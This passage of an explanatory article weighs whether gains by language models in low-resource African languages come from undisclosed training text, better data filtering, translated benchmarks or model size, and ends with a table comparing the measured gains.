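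Large models can still score close to chance in the languages with the least text. On the two-choice test in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, where guessing would score 50%, the largest model in each of six families scored between 60% and 69% in the lowest-resource group. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B scored almost 99% in the languages with the most text.

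### Whether hidden data explains the progress

Those who believe in a data limit have three replies to the objection. The first is that developers have found more text than the public knows about. There is some evidence for this in the Qwen models. Qwen 3.5 4B averaged 46.0 in the 20 African languages, while the older Qwen 3 4B, which has the same size and architecture, averaged 31.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba added African languages to the training data, since the newer series supports about 200 languages. After both models had trained on the same African text, the gap shrank from 14.5 points to 2.2, as one would expect if most of the gap came from text the older model had lacked.

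The second reply is that developers now get more out of the same archives. Better language identification can find mislabeled Hausa pages, and better filtering can remove machine-translated ones. Both would increase the supply of useful text without any new writing. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can say how much it contributes.

The third reply is that the tests overstate the models' ability. Most of the tests Yu and colleagues used are translations from English, so a model can score well in Igbo by drawing on what it already knew in English. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote the 7,500 question-and-answer pairs on culture in *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a harder kind of test on which open models did poorly. This reply is weaker against the progress in translation, where a model has to produce the language, and against the Swahili literacy test.

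If either of the first two replies is right, models have improved because of their text, so text is still the binding constraint but its supply isn't fixed. Both replies are hard to refute while developers keep their data secret. The best evidence for an effect of model size comes from controlled runs in which the text is known. When Longpre and colleagues increased model size while holding the total text at 25 billion tokens, the penalty for adding more languages shrank, so larger models do learn more from the same multilingual text. Increasing size also reduced the penalty more effectively than adding tokens did. But the largest model in those runs had eight billion parameters, so they can't show how much of a frontier model's ability in Swahili comes from its size.

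### The gains side by side

Whether more native text, a larger model or more fine-tuning helps most depends on the model's existing ability in the language. Qwen 3.5 4B had very little ability in Wolof or Ewe, and adding native text helped far more than any other addition. For Swahili in Gemma 3 12B, more text no longer raised the average score, and a larger model or better fine-tuning would probably help more. The table compares the measured gains, but scores from different tests are not on the same scale.

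| Input changed | Languages | Gain | Confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native text added to Qwen 3.5 4B | Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi, Wolof | 32.0 → 48.6 | The same run added text in 25 other languages; most tests are translations |
| African text mixture added to Qwen 3 8B | 20 African languages | 33.5 → 59.1 | Mixture includes code, mathematics and machine translations |
| The same mixture added to Gemma 3 12B | 20 African languages | 54.8 → 58.8 | As above; Gemma had more multilingual pretraining |
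| African text added to Qwen 3.5 4B | Swahili school exams | 35.4% → 50.3% | Not designed as a test of cause and effect |
| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on 4,060 documents | English into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu | 17.9 → 47.8 | Training and test documents come from the same health collection |
| Continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B | English into the same five languages | 17.9 → 58.5 | No health documents from the test collection in training |
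| Google's instruction tuning of Gemma 3 12B | African languages, mathematics | 24.1 → 36.5 | Unknown training data; prompts with worked examples |
| Google's instruction tuning of Gemma 3 12B | African languages, translation | 52.5 → 47.8 | As above |
| Size, Gemma 3 4B to 12B | 20 African languages | 40.3 → 54.8 | The larger model also read more text |
| Size, Qwen 3 4B to 14B | 20 African languages | 31.5 → 40.3 | Few African languages in pretraining |
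| Newer pretraining, Qwen 3 4B to Qwen 3.5 4B | 20 African languages | 31.5 → 46.0 | Unknown training data |
| Successive model releases in *M-GATE* | Low-resource languages, translation | 0.33 → 0.51 | Size, text and fine-tuning all changed |
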